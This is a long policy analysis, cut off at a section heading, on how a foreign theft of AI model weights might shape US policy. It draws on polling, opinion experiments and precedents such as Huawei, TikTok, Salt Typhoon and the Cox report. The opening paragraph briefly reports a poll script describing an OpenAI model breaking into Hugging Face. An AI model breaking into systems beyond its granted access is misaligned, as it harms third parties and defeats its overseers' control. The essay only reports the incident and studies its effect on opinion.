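Whether people can see the harm affects what they think the danger is. The best recent illustration is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which moved liberals to some extent but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's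 model breaking into Hugging Face. Catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to people who had taken it for scaremongering, most of whom had never heard of the incident. The comparison is loose, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random. Still, it suggests that an account of a model doing damage can build support for safety rules when an account of stolen weights might not.

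Congress can subpoena a domestic culprit. If the company protected its weights poorly, legislators can fine it or impose standards on the whole industry. If an employee carried the files out, prosecutors can charge them, and if the employee is a foreign national, the argument turns to hiring and visas, as the questions from Senators Grassley and Banks already did. When nobody in the United States is to blame, all the attention goes to the foreign state.

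### Four disclosures that changed little

An espionage shock, meaning a publicized case of real or alleged foreign spying that draws sudden political attention, does not reliably produce new policy. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the federal government's staff records, announced that intruders had breached its systems. They had taken security clearance files on more than 20 million people, which The Cipher Brief says could be used to find employees who are in debt or otherwise vulnerable. The agency's director resigned and the government reorganized its background checks. Officials indicated that they suspected China, but the Obama administration made no formal accusation and imposed no sanctions for the breach. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, spoke of it with something close to professional admiration and said that American spies would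 have done the same given the chance.

Clapper's remark is relevant to a weight theft. American governments have long treated spying on other governments as fair play and stealing from companies to help one's own industry as cheating. A frontier model belongs to a company, so stealing its weights would count as cheating if a Chinese developer ended up with them. If an intelligence agency kept them for its own hacking, the theft would look more like ordinary espionage, and some officials might prefer to say little about it.

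The public did not push very hard for punishment either. SecurityWeek reported a poll of 1,026 people, commissioned by a data security company, in which 92 percent wanted some government reaction when foreign states compromised government data. The most popular choice was diplomatic talks, at 45 percent, and roughly a third wanted trade sanctions. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* discussed survey data that suggested similar caution about a later espionage campaign. In December 2015, Congress passed a law to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats. This fits Kingdon's prediction almost exactly, because the law's sponsors had been trying to pass it since before the breach, and it would have done little to protect the personnel files.

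The Salt Typhoon case had a firmer attribution and more alarming victims. In the autumn of 2024, the press revealed that Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone companies, and officials later counted at least nine. The hackers took call records and targeted the phones of people in politics, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. It also proposed requiring them to certify their security plans every year. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company around the same time. In November 2025 the commission, now with a Republican majority, voted two to one to rescind the ruling. It said its predecessors had misread the law, and it cited security steps that the carriers had voluntarily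 agreed to take.

A security duty placed on American companies after a proven Chinese intrusion lasted less than a year, even though the incoming president was among the targets. Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence against expecting a theft to produce lasting security standards. The ruling was vulnerable because one agency had adopted it on a contested reading of an old statute, without a vote in Congress. A new statute would be harder to undo. But customers could still make calls throughout the intrusion, and no constituency formed to defend the rule. Stealing a chatbot's weights would not interrupt its users' service either.

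The closest precedent inside an AI laboratory drew little response. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's designs from a forum where employees discussed them, but did not reach the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff and the board in April but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* broke the story in July 2024. By then the breach was more than a year old, and it involved no foreign state, no stolen weights and no visible damage. It led to no federal rule or statute.

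The OpenAI intrusion could have become a scandal about concealment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, had warned the board after the intrusion that the company was doing too little to keep Chinese spies out. If the hacker had taken a model or worked for the Chinese government, the fifteen months of silence might have become the main issue, and incident reporting the main remedy. The episode also suggests how such a case can stay hidden, because the company decided whom to inform based on its own judgement of who the hacker probably was.

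Unlike the other cases, Linwei Ding's had a named culprit in the United States and evidence that would stand up in court. Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, it was the first American conviction for economic espionage specifically about AI. Yet it is hard to name a law or regulation that resulted. Existing criminal law covered what Ding had done, and a verdict makes the public feel that someone has dealt with the matter. The facts also came out slowly over the nearly two years between charge and verdict. An insider's theft of weights could likewise lead to no new law or regulation, particularly if prosecutors asked officials to say little before the trial.

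### DeepSeek, a surprise without a proven theft

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Its chat program became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Within a week of the release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but nobody had shown that DeepSeek stole any weights.

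The release of DeepSeek's R1 model was a stronger focusing event than most thefts would be, because the public, investors and Congress all learned of it at once and could see the loss on a stock chart and try the product on their phones. Nine days after the release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off trade and joint research in AI with China, but it got no vote that year. Smaller measures went through, with Texas and New York soon barring the app from government devices.

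People also drew conflicting conclusions from the event. Some thought Washington should tighten its chip controls, and others thought the controls had failed. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, which was an argument for competing harder. When the Chinese model GLM-5.2 caused a similar stir in 2026, The Cipher Brief reported warnings that export controls were slowing American companies down while China caught up on its own. That argument becomes much weaker if China caught up by stealing. People can respond to a surprisingly capable Chinese model by arguing that America should build faster, with fewer rules. A proven theft is an argument for protecting what America has already built, although Washington could decide to do both.

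Consumers were less suspicious than politicians and downloaded the app in huge numbers, though Americans in surveys say they want less of this kind of technology. Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict various technologies, as a pilot for a larger study. Average support for encouraging an advanced technology was 3.5 when its owner was domestic and 2.6 when its owner was a foreign competitor.

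### Experiments on public opinion

Nobody appears to have tested how Americans react to learning that a foreign state has copied a model's weights. The closest substitute is Yeung and Xu's *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* In September 2023, they showed some respondents a short warning about China, randomly attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The warning said, among other things, that China's intelligence services were stealing information and had become the top threat to American technological competitiveness. A control group read nothing. The analysis covers 3,334 Democrats and Republicans, who rated four policies on a five-point scale.

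| Policy | Change among Republicans | Change among Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Financial support for companies in strategic industries | +0.14 to +0.27 | +0.21 to +0.37 |
| More military spending | +0.12 to +0.21 | +0.08 to +0.19 |
| Limits on scientific exchange with China | +0.02 to +0.10 | +0.19 to +0.32 |
| Much less trade with China, even at a cost to consumers | +0.03 to +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.29 |

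The ranges cover the three messengers and are not adjusted for respondents' characteristics. Every estimate is positive, although several for Republicans are too small to distinguish from zero. The largest effects are around a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, which is respectable for one paragraph of text. Support for industrial policy rose in both parties, and a message from the opposing party's president did not provoke a backlash. An earlier experiment by Rachel Myrick had suggested that it would, but Yeung and Xu ran theirs after the parties had come to agree about China. Yeung and Xu did not ask about AI or safety rules.

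Fear of China does not make people support every restriction. In *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, Bulman (2022) found that people who feared conflict with China had become less supportive of tariffs since 2018, apparently because they thought trade made war less likely. The findings drew on a representative survey of 1,016 Americans and a second, unrepresentative survey of 1,015.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment that did deal with AI. Respondents read either a call to stay ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or an appeal to common humanity. The sample was apparently the 2,000 people surveyed for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Only the war warning changed responses much, and it cut agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 percent. The call to stay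 ahead of China had little effect, but this is weak evidence about a theft today because the respondents answered in 2018, when people knew far less about AI.

The largest reported shift in opinion on regulation comes from the survey with the weakest design. America's New Majority Project asked Americans whether they wanted policies that limit rapid AI development, then had them consider the threat of China leading in AI and asked again. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent but remained higher than support for developing AI as fast as possible, which rose from 19 to 33 percent. Because the same people answered twice, with an argument for one side in between, some may have changed their answers to please the questioner.

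More recent polls that include the trade-off in the question support that point. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a poll that a campaign group for artists commissioned. Americans do care about the lead, Republicans more than Democrats. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

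Voters already favour many of the policies that a theft would put on the agenda. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 1,228 people taken just before the DeepSeek panic, 68 percent supported mandatory cybersecurity standards to protect advanced AI from foreign theft and 9 percent opposed them. Asked how to keep a lead over China, 45 percent chose export controls and security requirements, and 25 percent chose subsidies and lighter regulation. Because support is already so high, a theft could change how much voters care about weight security more than it could change which side they take.

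Calling a measure a matter of national security may not win it more support, either. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release, but only 59 percent supported federal national-security testing. Safety testing had the support of 72 percent of each party, while national-security testing had the support of 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. The wording differed in other ways, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Still, a legislator trying to pass a testing law after a theft would have some reason to keep calling it a safety test, at least when talking to Democrats.

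## The Huawei and TikTok cases

The campaigns against Huawei and TikTok show how American officials acted on fear of China over many years. Huawei makes telecommunications equipment, including antennas and switches for mobile phone networks. TikTok is a video app from the Beijing company ByteDance. In both cases, officials argued that the Chinese government could force the company to act for it, and neither case began with a proven theft. The restrictions on Huawei have outlasted two changes of president, but TikTok survived a law that Congress had passed by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld.

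### Huawei, from a committee report to a worldwide chip ban

Chinese companies had met this kind of opposition before. In 2005, when the state oil company CNOOC bid for the American oil company Unocal, members of the American elite called on the president to act on grounds of national security (Nyman, *‘Red Storm Ahead’*, 2014). CNOOC withdrew its bid, and Chevron bought Unocal. Andrew Campion's *From CNOOC to Huawei* (2020) applies securitization theory to CNOOC and Huawei. Ding Di's *美国对华关系安全化评析* (2023), a Chinese assessment of how Washington securitized its relations with Beijing, cites Campion in arguing that Americans had decided in advance that China was a threat, based more on belief than on fact. That would explain why the case against Huawei changed so little over the years, but not why Congress took six years to act on it.

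The House Intelligence Committee made that case in October 2012, after a year-long investigation of Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese equipment maker. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat warned that China could use the companies' equipment to spy on American networks or disrupt them, and complained that neither company had properly explained its ties to the Chinese state. They urged the government to keep the equipment out of its systems and private companies to buy elsewhere. The public report contained no proof that Huawei had spied, though the committee put further material in a classified annex. Reuters reported days later that a separate White House review had also found no clear evidence of spying by Huawei.

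This was a complete securitizing move, but most of its audience did little. The largest American carriers already avoided Huawei, and small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap.

By 2018 policymakers' attitudes toward Huawei had changed more than the evidence against it. 5G mobile networks were about to connect far more machines, and the Trump administration had begun to describe China as a strategic competitor. *Why the Sino-US technology relationship has changed?*, Huang's master's thesis on presidential speeches, traces how the security argument spread. The administration first declared that economic security was national security, then extended the claim from trade to technology, then named China as the culprit, and finally acted against particular companies. On this reading, Huawei's own conduct had little to do with when the administration acted.

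In August 2018 Congress passed section 889 of the defence act for 2019. It barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese firms, and later from doing business with contractors that used it. *Keeping Close Watch* (Reale, 2020) attributes the law to alarm over reported cyberattacks and the growing threat from China. The House passed the act by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, but those votes covered the whole defence budget, so they are weak evidence of support for the Huawei ban. Huawei sued, calling the section a punishment without trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit in 2020, ruling that Congress may decide how the government spends its money.

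In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply them. The formal ground was an indictment that accused Huawei of deceiving banks and evading sanctions on Iran, although most of the public argument was about spying through phone networks. The department issued a temporary licence so that rural carriers could keep their networks running, and renewed it until August 2020.

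The listing left a large gap, because Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan. The Commerce Department closed that gap in 2020 with its foreign direct product rules. In May it claimed control over chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. In August it extended the rules to chips of any design if Huawei was a party to the sale. Ding Di notes that the department also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 countries. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying Huawei in September.

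With this rule, the United States was telling a factory in Taiwan which Chinese customer it could serve, and it is hard to imagine Congress or American allies accepting that in 2012. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had to sell its cheaper phone brand. Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, and its revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024.

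### Who paid for removing Huawei's equipment

Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment already in use cost the government much more than keeping new equipment out, and Congress was slow to pay for it. A March 2020 law set up a programme to reimburse small carriers for replacing the equipment. That September, the Federal Communications Commission estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, and in December Congress provided $1.9 billion. The carriers then applied for $5.6 billion. The commission cut this to $4.98 billion but was still $3.08 billion short, so it could promise most carriers only about 40% of what they needed.

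The shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress allowed the commission to borrow the rest against the proceeds of a future auction of radio frequencies. That was more than twelve years after the committee's warning, and legislators had accepted that the threat was real well before they funded the equipment's removal. Some rural carriers could not afford replacements and spent much of those twelve years running equipment that the government called dangerous.

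### Britain's reversal

The United States also lobbied Britain for a full ban on Huawei, which Britain at first refused. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government allowed the company to supply up to 35 percent of the outer part of British 5G networks but nothing in the core, where the most sensitive functions run. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament rebelled in favour of a full ban.

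In July the government reversed its decision, banning purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and giving carriers until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment they already had. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, expected this to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The American chip rule had changed in those six months, but Huawei had not been caught doing anything new. British cyber security officials concluded that the American restrictions would make Huawei's equipment riskier, because the company would have to replace familiar components with others that the officials could not vet with confidence. The rebels and the souring British view of China also mattered, and nobody can cleanly separate their influence from that of the chip rule. The British ban does not prove that Britain had come to believe the original American claim, because a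 country with enough control over supply chains can change its allies' options without first persuading them.

### TikTok, from blocked orders to a statute

In August 2020, President Trump signed one order barring transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, after 45 days and another giving the company 90 days to sell TikTok's American business. In the first order, he warned that China could use the app's data to track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies.

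A judge in Washington blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores hours before it was due to take effect, and in October a judge in Philadelphia, Wendy Beetlestone, blocked the wider restrictions. Both found that the emergency powers law Trump had used probably did not let him ban an app for exchanging videos and messages. Beetlestone added that the government's own account of the threat was "phrased in the hypothetical." President Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021.

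Congress then took up the claim, and it could write a new law instead of stretching an old one. In late 2022 it banned TikTok from federal devices. In March 2023 a House committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, who struggled to convince members that the app protected users' data, according to CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023). A year later the same committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. TikTok had urged its users to call their representatives, and the many calls seem to have persuaded some members that the app could mobilize Americans.

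The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 on 13 March 2024. In April Congress enacted a revised version as part of a package of foreign aid and related bills, by 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The March vote is a better measure of members' views on TikTok because it was on that bill alone.

Public support was going the other way. Pew Research Center asked Americans four times whether the government should ban TikTok.

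| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose a ban |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% | 27% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% | 28% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% |

Most of the drop in public support came before Congress voted. The law therefore fits Roe's view that the formal support of a legislature matters more than the moral support of the public. The drop also left the law with few defenders outside Washington when a president decided not to enforce it.

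### What the Supreme Court accepted

ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The government defended it on the grounds that China could collect data on Americans and covertly manipulate what they watched. The appeals court accepted both reasons and held that the law passed even the strictest First Amendment test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*.

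On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on narrower grounds. According to Justia's summary, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They found that the law did not target any particular content, so it had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The interest in preventing China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users was enough to meet that test. The justices did not need the argument about manipulation, which would have been harder to separate from the content of the videos.

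The justices asked whether the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and did not require proof that China had ever taken the data. They gave weight to Chinese laws that require companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Bomboy (2025), in *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*, quotes their reference to "well-supported national security concerns." Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that he was glad the Court had not relied on classified evidence the government had kept from TikTok's lawyers.

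The case now met nearly all the tests of securitization theory. Officials had claimed there was a threat, Congress had approved a measure that courts had blocked in another form four years earlier, and the Supreme Court had upheld it.

### How a president suspended the law and settled the case

The law began to lose force before it took effect, when Biden, who would have one day left in office after the deadline, said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went dark on the weekend of the deadline but returned so quickly that many users hardly missed it, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

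Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but had since promised to save it. The law let a president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and only with evidence of significant progress toward a sale. Trump granted five extensions, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, according to Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority*. He also told Attorney General Pam Bondi not to enforce the law.

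This worked because, under the law, companies such as Apple and Google faced enormous fines for carrying the app only if the Justice Department sought them. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* pointed out in advance that a suspension's effect would depend on whether those companies trusted the government's assurances. Apple and Google hesitated for almost four weeks, then put TikTok back in their stores after Bondi wrote to reassure them.

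The deal followed in January 2026, when a new American company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the app's data and most of its American operations. The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15 percent each, while ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit of 20. MeriTalk's *TikTok’s Ownership Changed, Lawmakers Want to Know What Didn’t* quotes Trump thanking the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for approving the arrangement when he "could have gone the other way."

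ByteDance also keeps the recommendation algorithm, which decides what each user sees, and licenses it to the new company to retrain on American data. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors have challenged this arrangement in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argue that the licence breaks the law's ban on any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). The Justice Department replied in June that they had sued too late and had suffered no injury that gave them a right to sue (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled.

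Congress has complained without doing much. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, asked in January whether China still had influence over the algorithm, and Democratic Senator Ed Markey wanted an investigation. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reported in July that the company's security chief would testify on 15 September. Kommersant's *The Information* reported in November that TikTok had pulled out of a planned appearance and that the committee now expected it at a public roundtable on 15 December. The committee, the main overseer of the deal, is temporary and might soon cease to exist. VOA's *Moolenaar urges next Congress to continue bipartisan China committee* (2026) describes Moolenaar's appeal to the Congress that convenes in January 2027 to renew it.

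### Desecuritization by bargain

TikTok's return to ordinary politics was quicker and stranger than the détente that Wæver took as his model of desecuritization. The president began to treat the app as an asset whose price and ownership he could negotiate, and he brought in the leader of China, the state that was supposed to be the threat, as a partner to the sale. He did this although nobody in authority had announced that the danger had passed and no new evidence had cleared ByteDance.

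In July 2026 the government's lawyers concluded that the administration could itself use TikTok again, despite the 2022 law that bans it from federal devices. Masnick, Bode and Gellis object in *bytedance* that ByteDance still owns part of the company and that people are still using the same app. They infer from the lack of fuss that the original alarm was baseless. That goes too far, since a danger can persist after politicians lose interest in it. But the lack of fuss does show how much the alarm had depended on a president willing to act on it.

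Trump openly sought better relations with China over TikTok and suffered little visible political damage. Party loyalty probably helped, because few Republicans wanted to fight him over an app that millions of their voters used. Ding Di had argued in 2023 that even a president who wanted better relations could not openly seek them. In Ding's account, American politicians gained at home by calling China a threat, and when their measures failed to deliver security, the failure pushed them toward harsher ones.

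Huawei has been harder to release from restrictions, although Trump was ready to bargain over it too. In May 2019 he called the company very dangerous but said in the same remarks that a trade deal might include it. A year earlier, after an appeal from Xi, he had lifted a ban on American supplies to ZTE in exchange for a $1 billion fine and a change of management. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress left the provision out of the final version of the defence act that contained section 889. In December 2019 Congress barred the Commerce Department from taking Huawei off the Entity List until the department certified that the company had met several conditions.

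Huawei's Entity List restriction is harder for a president to suspend than the TikTok law, which depended on the Justice Department to enforce it and so could be suspended by doing nothing. A company stays on the Entity List until the government removes it, and suppliers have to assume in the meantime that the restriction applies. The Commerce Department can still allow sales by approving licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to figures that Congress released, though not all of those sales necessarily took place.

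### The public evidence

Huawei's and TikTok's accusers could not point to a public case in which the Chinese state had used either company in the way they feared. The comparison below covers what was publicly known.

| | Huawei | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| What officials feared | Spying through phone networks, or shutting them down | Collecting data on Americans, or shaping what they watch |
| Why they thought Beijing could do it | Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work | The same law, and engineers in China who maintain the algorithm |
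| Closest thing to public proof | Serious security flaws, and a jury's finding that Huawei took trade secrets from T-Mobile, an American carrier that sold its phones | ByteDance's admission that employees had obtained journalists' data |
| What remained unproven | That the Chinese state directed either | That the Chinese state was involved |

The evidence on Huawei was more technical than the evidence on TikTok. British officials had inspected the company's code for years, and in 2019 they reported serious flaws in its engineering, though they did not think the Chinese state had caused them. In February 2020 American officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the access points built for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their evidence.

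In the TikTok case, ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had looked at the data of American journalists while trying to find out who was leaking to them. This proved that staff could misuse the data and embarrassed a company that had promised otherwise, but the motive was corporate. KIOS's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that there has never been public evidence that the Chinese government used TikTok for mass data collection or propaganda, though national security experts still consider the fear reasonable.

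Huang concludes from the lack of proof that Washington had no sufficient reason to act. The thesis cites the heads of Apple and Google, who told Congress they had no solid evidence of Chinese theft of intellectual property. But they were speaking about their own companies, and Google had announced in 2010 that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack from China. Demanding proof of a capability is also a problem, because a government that waits until someone has shut down its phone network will exclude the supplier too late. The argument from capability, however, applies to every company under Chinese law, so it doesn't help officials decide which ones to restrict.

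The one theft that a court had established did much less harm to Huawei than accusations that nobody had publicly proved. In 2017 a Seattle jury found that Huawei had misappropriated trade secrets from T-Mobile after Huawei's engineers copied T-Mobile's robot for testing phones. The jury awarded $4.8 million for breach of contract, and the verdict did not lead directly to any restriction on Huawei. Prosecutors later brought criminal charges over the same conduct.

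### Was the real motive commercial?

A sceptic might say that Washington used security as a pretext for protecting American business. If so, we would expect American competitors to have gained the most and officials to have avoided measures that cost American companies heavily.

The Huawei case fits this badly. No American company made a full range of 5G radio equipment, so the main beneficiaries were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. In 2020 William Barr, the attorney general, suggested that the United States and its allies buy a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson, which would have made little sense if there had been an American champion to protect. American suppliers also lost a large customer. Huawei said it had bought about $11 billion of American goods in 2018. Ding Di cites an industry estimate that American chip companies could lose 8 percent of the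 world market and 16 percent of their revenue if export controls on China continued.

A broader economic motive is more plausible. The chip rules of 2020 crippled Huawei's phone business, including its sales in China, which posed no obvious danger to American networks. A desire to hold back a technological rival explains this better than concern for the security of phone calls. But officials had by then defined technological leadership as a matter of national security. Weakening Huawei's chip design therefore served both motives, which had become nearly impossible to tell apart.

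TikTok's American rivals had a clear interest in weakening it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had hired a consulting firm to turn public opinion against TikTok, as *The Washington Post* revealed in 2022. The shareholders now suing over the deal say they own stock in companies that the law should have helped. But the law would have protected Meta and Google only if TikTok had closed or weakened, and it did neither. The deal left TikTok a strong competitor, with investors who included Trump's political allies. Some of them had donated to groups that support him, and MGX had used $2 billion in cryptocurrency from a Trump family company for another deal, according to CBS News.

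Commercial interest explains the settlement of the TikTok case much better than it explains the law. Members of Congress from both parties voted for the law after classified briefings, and few had any stake in who would own the app. ByteDance would have had no reason to sell without the security argument, but once it had to sell, the president could influence who bought the app. Commercial interest could also shape how a security measure is carried out after a weight theft, if the measure gave the White House valuable licences, contracts or exemptions to distribute.

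### What an actual theft would change

The US government restricted both companies for what they might do, so it evidently doesn't need a theft to adopt drastic measures against Chinese technology. A theft would therefore explain less of the policy that followed it, because suspicion alone would probably have led to some of the same measures eventually, as it did after six years for Huawei and nearly four for TikTok. A theft could bring those measures sooner by giving hesitant legislators an event to respond to.

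An accusation of theft is also easier to test than a warning about what a company could do. Nobody could prove that Beijing would never order Huawei to spy. But if the government said that a particular Chinese agency had copied a particular model, the accused could deny it and outside experts could ask for the evidence. If that evidence withstood scrutiny, it would be stronger than anything officials published about Huawei or TikTok, but if it did not, officials would be in a worse position than if they had only warned of a risk. Gorsuch's remark on secret evidence suggests that at least one justice would be uneasy if the government justified restrictions with an attribution it refused to disclose.

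The measures used against Huawei and TikTok would not fit a theft of model weights well. Removing Huawei's equipment ended a continuing exposure, and a sale was supposed to do the same for TikTok, but neither measure could recover weights that had already been copied. Officials could punish the thief, but if it was an intelligence agency, there might be no company to ban. They might then target Chinese AI companies that had no proven part in the theft, arguing that any of them could be made to use the stolen model or help improve it. Congress has already accepted that argument about compulsion for both Huawei and TikTok.

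Whether such measures lasted would depend on whom they hurt. A listing that cut off a Chinese AI laboratory from American suppliers would resemble Huawei's, because it would affect few American voters. A ban on Chinese models that American companies had already built into their products would be closer to the TikTok law, because many users would oppose the ban. A president who wanted something else from Beijing could trade away either measure, although no deal could ensure that every copy of the weights had been deleted.

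## The Cox report of 1999 and the controls on American satellites

The campaigns against Huawei and TikTok rested mostly on what Chinese companies might do. An earlier scandal is a closer precedent for a weight theft, because it began with published allegations that China had already obtained American technology. In 1998 and 1999 a House select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets and, separately, whether Chinese spies had obtained the designs of American nuclear warheads. The most expensive result was the return of commercial satellites to the list of controlled weapons. That change became law seven months before the public could read the committee's report, though later accounts often confuse the two matters and credit the report with everything that followed.

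### Advice to Chinese rocket engineers

American companies began sending satellites to China for launch in 1990. Chinese rockets failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996, and satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral were lost. After the 1996 failure, insurers wanted outsiders to confirm that the Chinese had found the fault. Loral chaired a review committee that met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing. Loral admitted that the committee gave the Chinese engineers a report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *China*.

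The Cox committee concluded that the companies had given technical help without the required licences, but nothing was stolen in this half of the affair. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million. The military value of the help was modest. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that Chinese rockets and missiles may have become more reliable but gained nothing in range, payload or accuracy.

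The scandal started in April 1998, when *The New York Times* revealed that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. It also reported that President Clinton had waived sanctions that February so that Loral could export another satellite, and that Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in the 1996 election cycle. Loral denied asking for favours. The Republican Congress now had both partisan and security reasons to investigate.

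| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | *The New York Times* reports the investigation of Loral and Hughes |
| 18 June 1998 | The House creates the Cox committee |
| 15 October 1998 | Donald Rumsfeld, who had led a commission on missile threats, points to a problem with nuclear secrets |
| 17 October 1998 | Clinton signs the defence act that moves satellites to the munitions list |
| 3 January 1999 | The committee issues its classified report |
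| 8 March 1999 | Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, dismisses the scientist Wen Ho Lee |
| 15 March 1999 | The satellite transfer takes effect |
| 25 May 1999 | The committee publishes a declassified version |
| 5 October 1999 | Clinton signs the next defence act, which creates the National Nuclear Security Administration |

Several accounts, including the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), get this order wrong and attribute the transfer to the Cox report. The Cox report praised Congress for having already "properly reversed" the looser policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* notes.

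### What Congress changed in October 1998

Until 1996 the State Department had licensed at least some exports of commercial satellites as munitions. Clinton then gave the Commerce Department authority over all of them, under less strict rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Public Law 105-261, the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for 1999, returned satellites and related items to the State Department. It also required Defense Department monitors at foreign launches, paid for by the companies, and a State Department licence for anyone who helped investigate a failed launch.

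The law came six months after the first press reports, whereas the first statutory ban on Huawei came six years after the House warned about the company. Kingdon's account of policy windows explains much of the speed. Congress could restore an arrangement it had known for years instead of designing a new one, and it needed no large appropriation. It also passed the provision as part of a defence act, without separate committee hearings or floor debate, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University assessment (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999).

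The remedy did not match the offence very well. The companies had got into trouble for advising China about rockets. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) explains that their Commerce Department licences covered the satellites but had never covered that advice. Congress moved the whole industry's satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, including sales that had nothing to do with China, when it could have just tightened the rules on failure investigations. The act exempted launches in allied countries, or by their nationals, from some of its new requirements, but Johnston and colleagues found that the State Department's regulations restricted allies just as tightly.

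### The fall in American market share, and the argument over its cause

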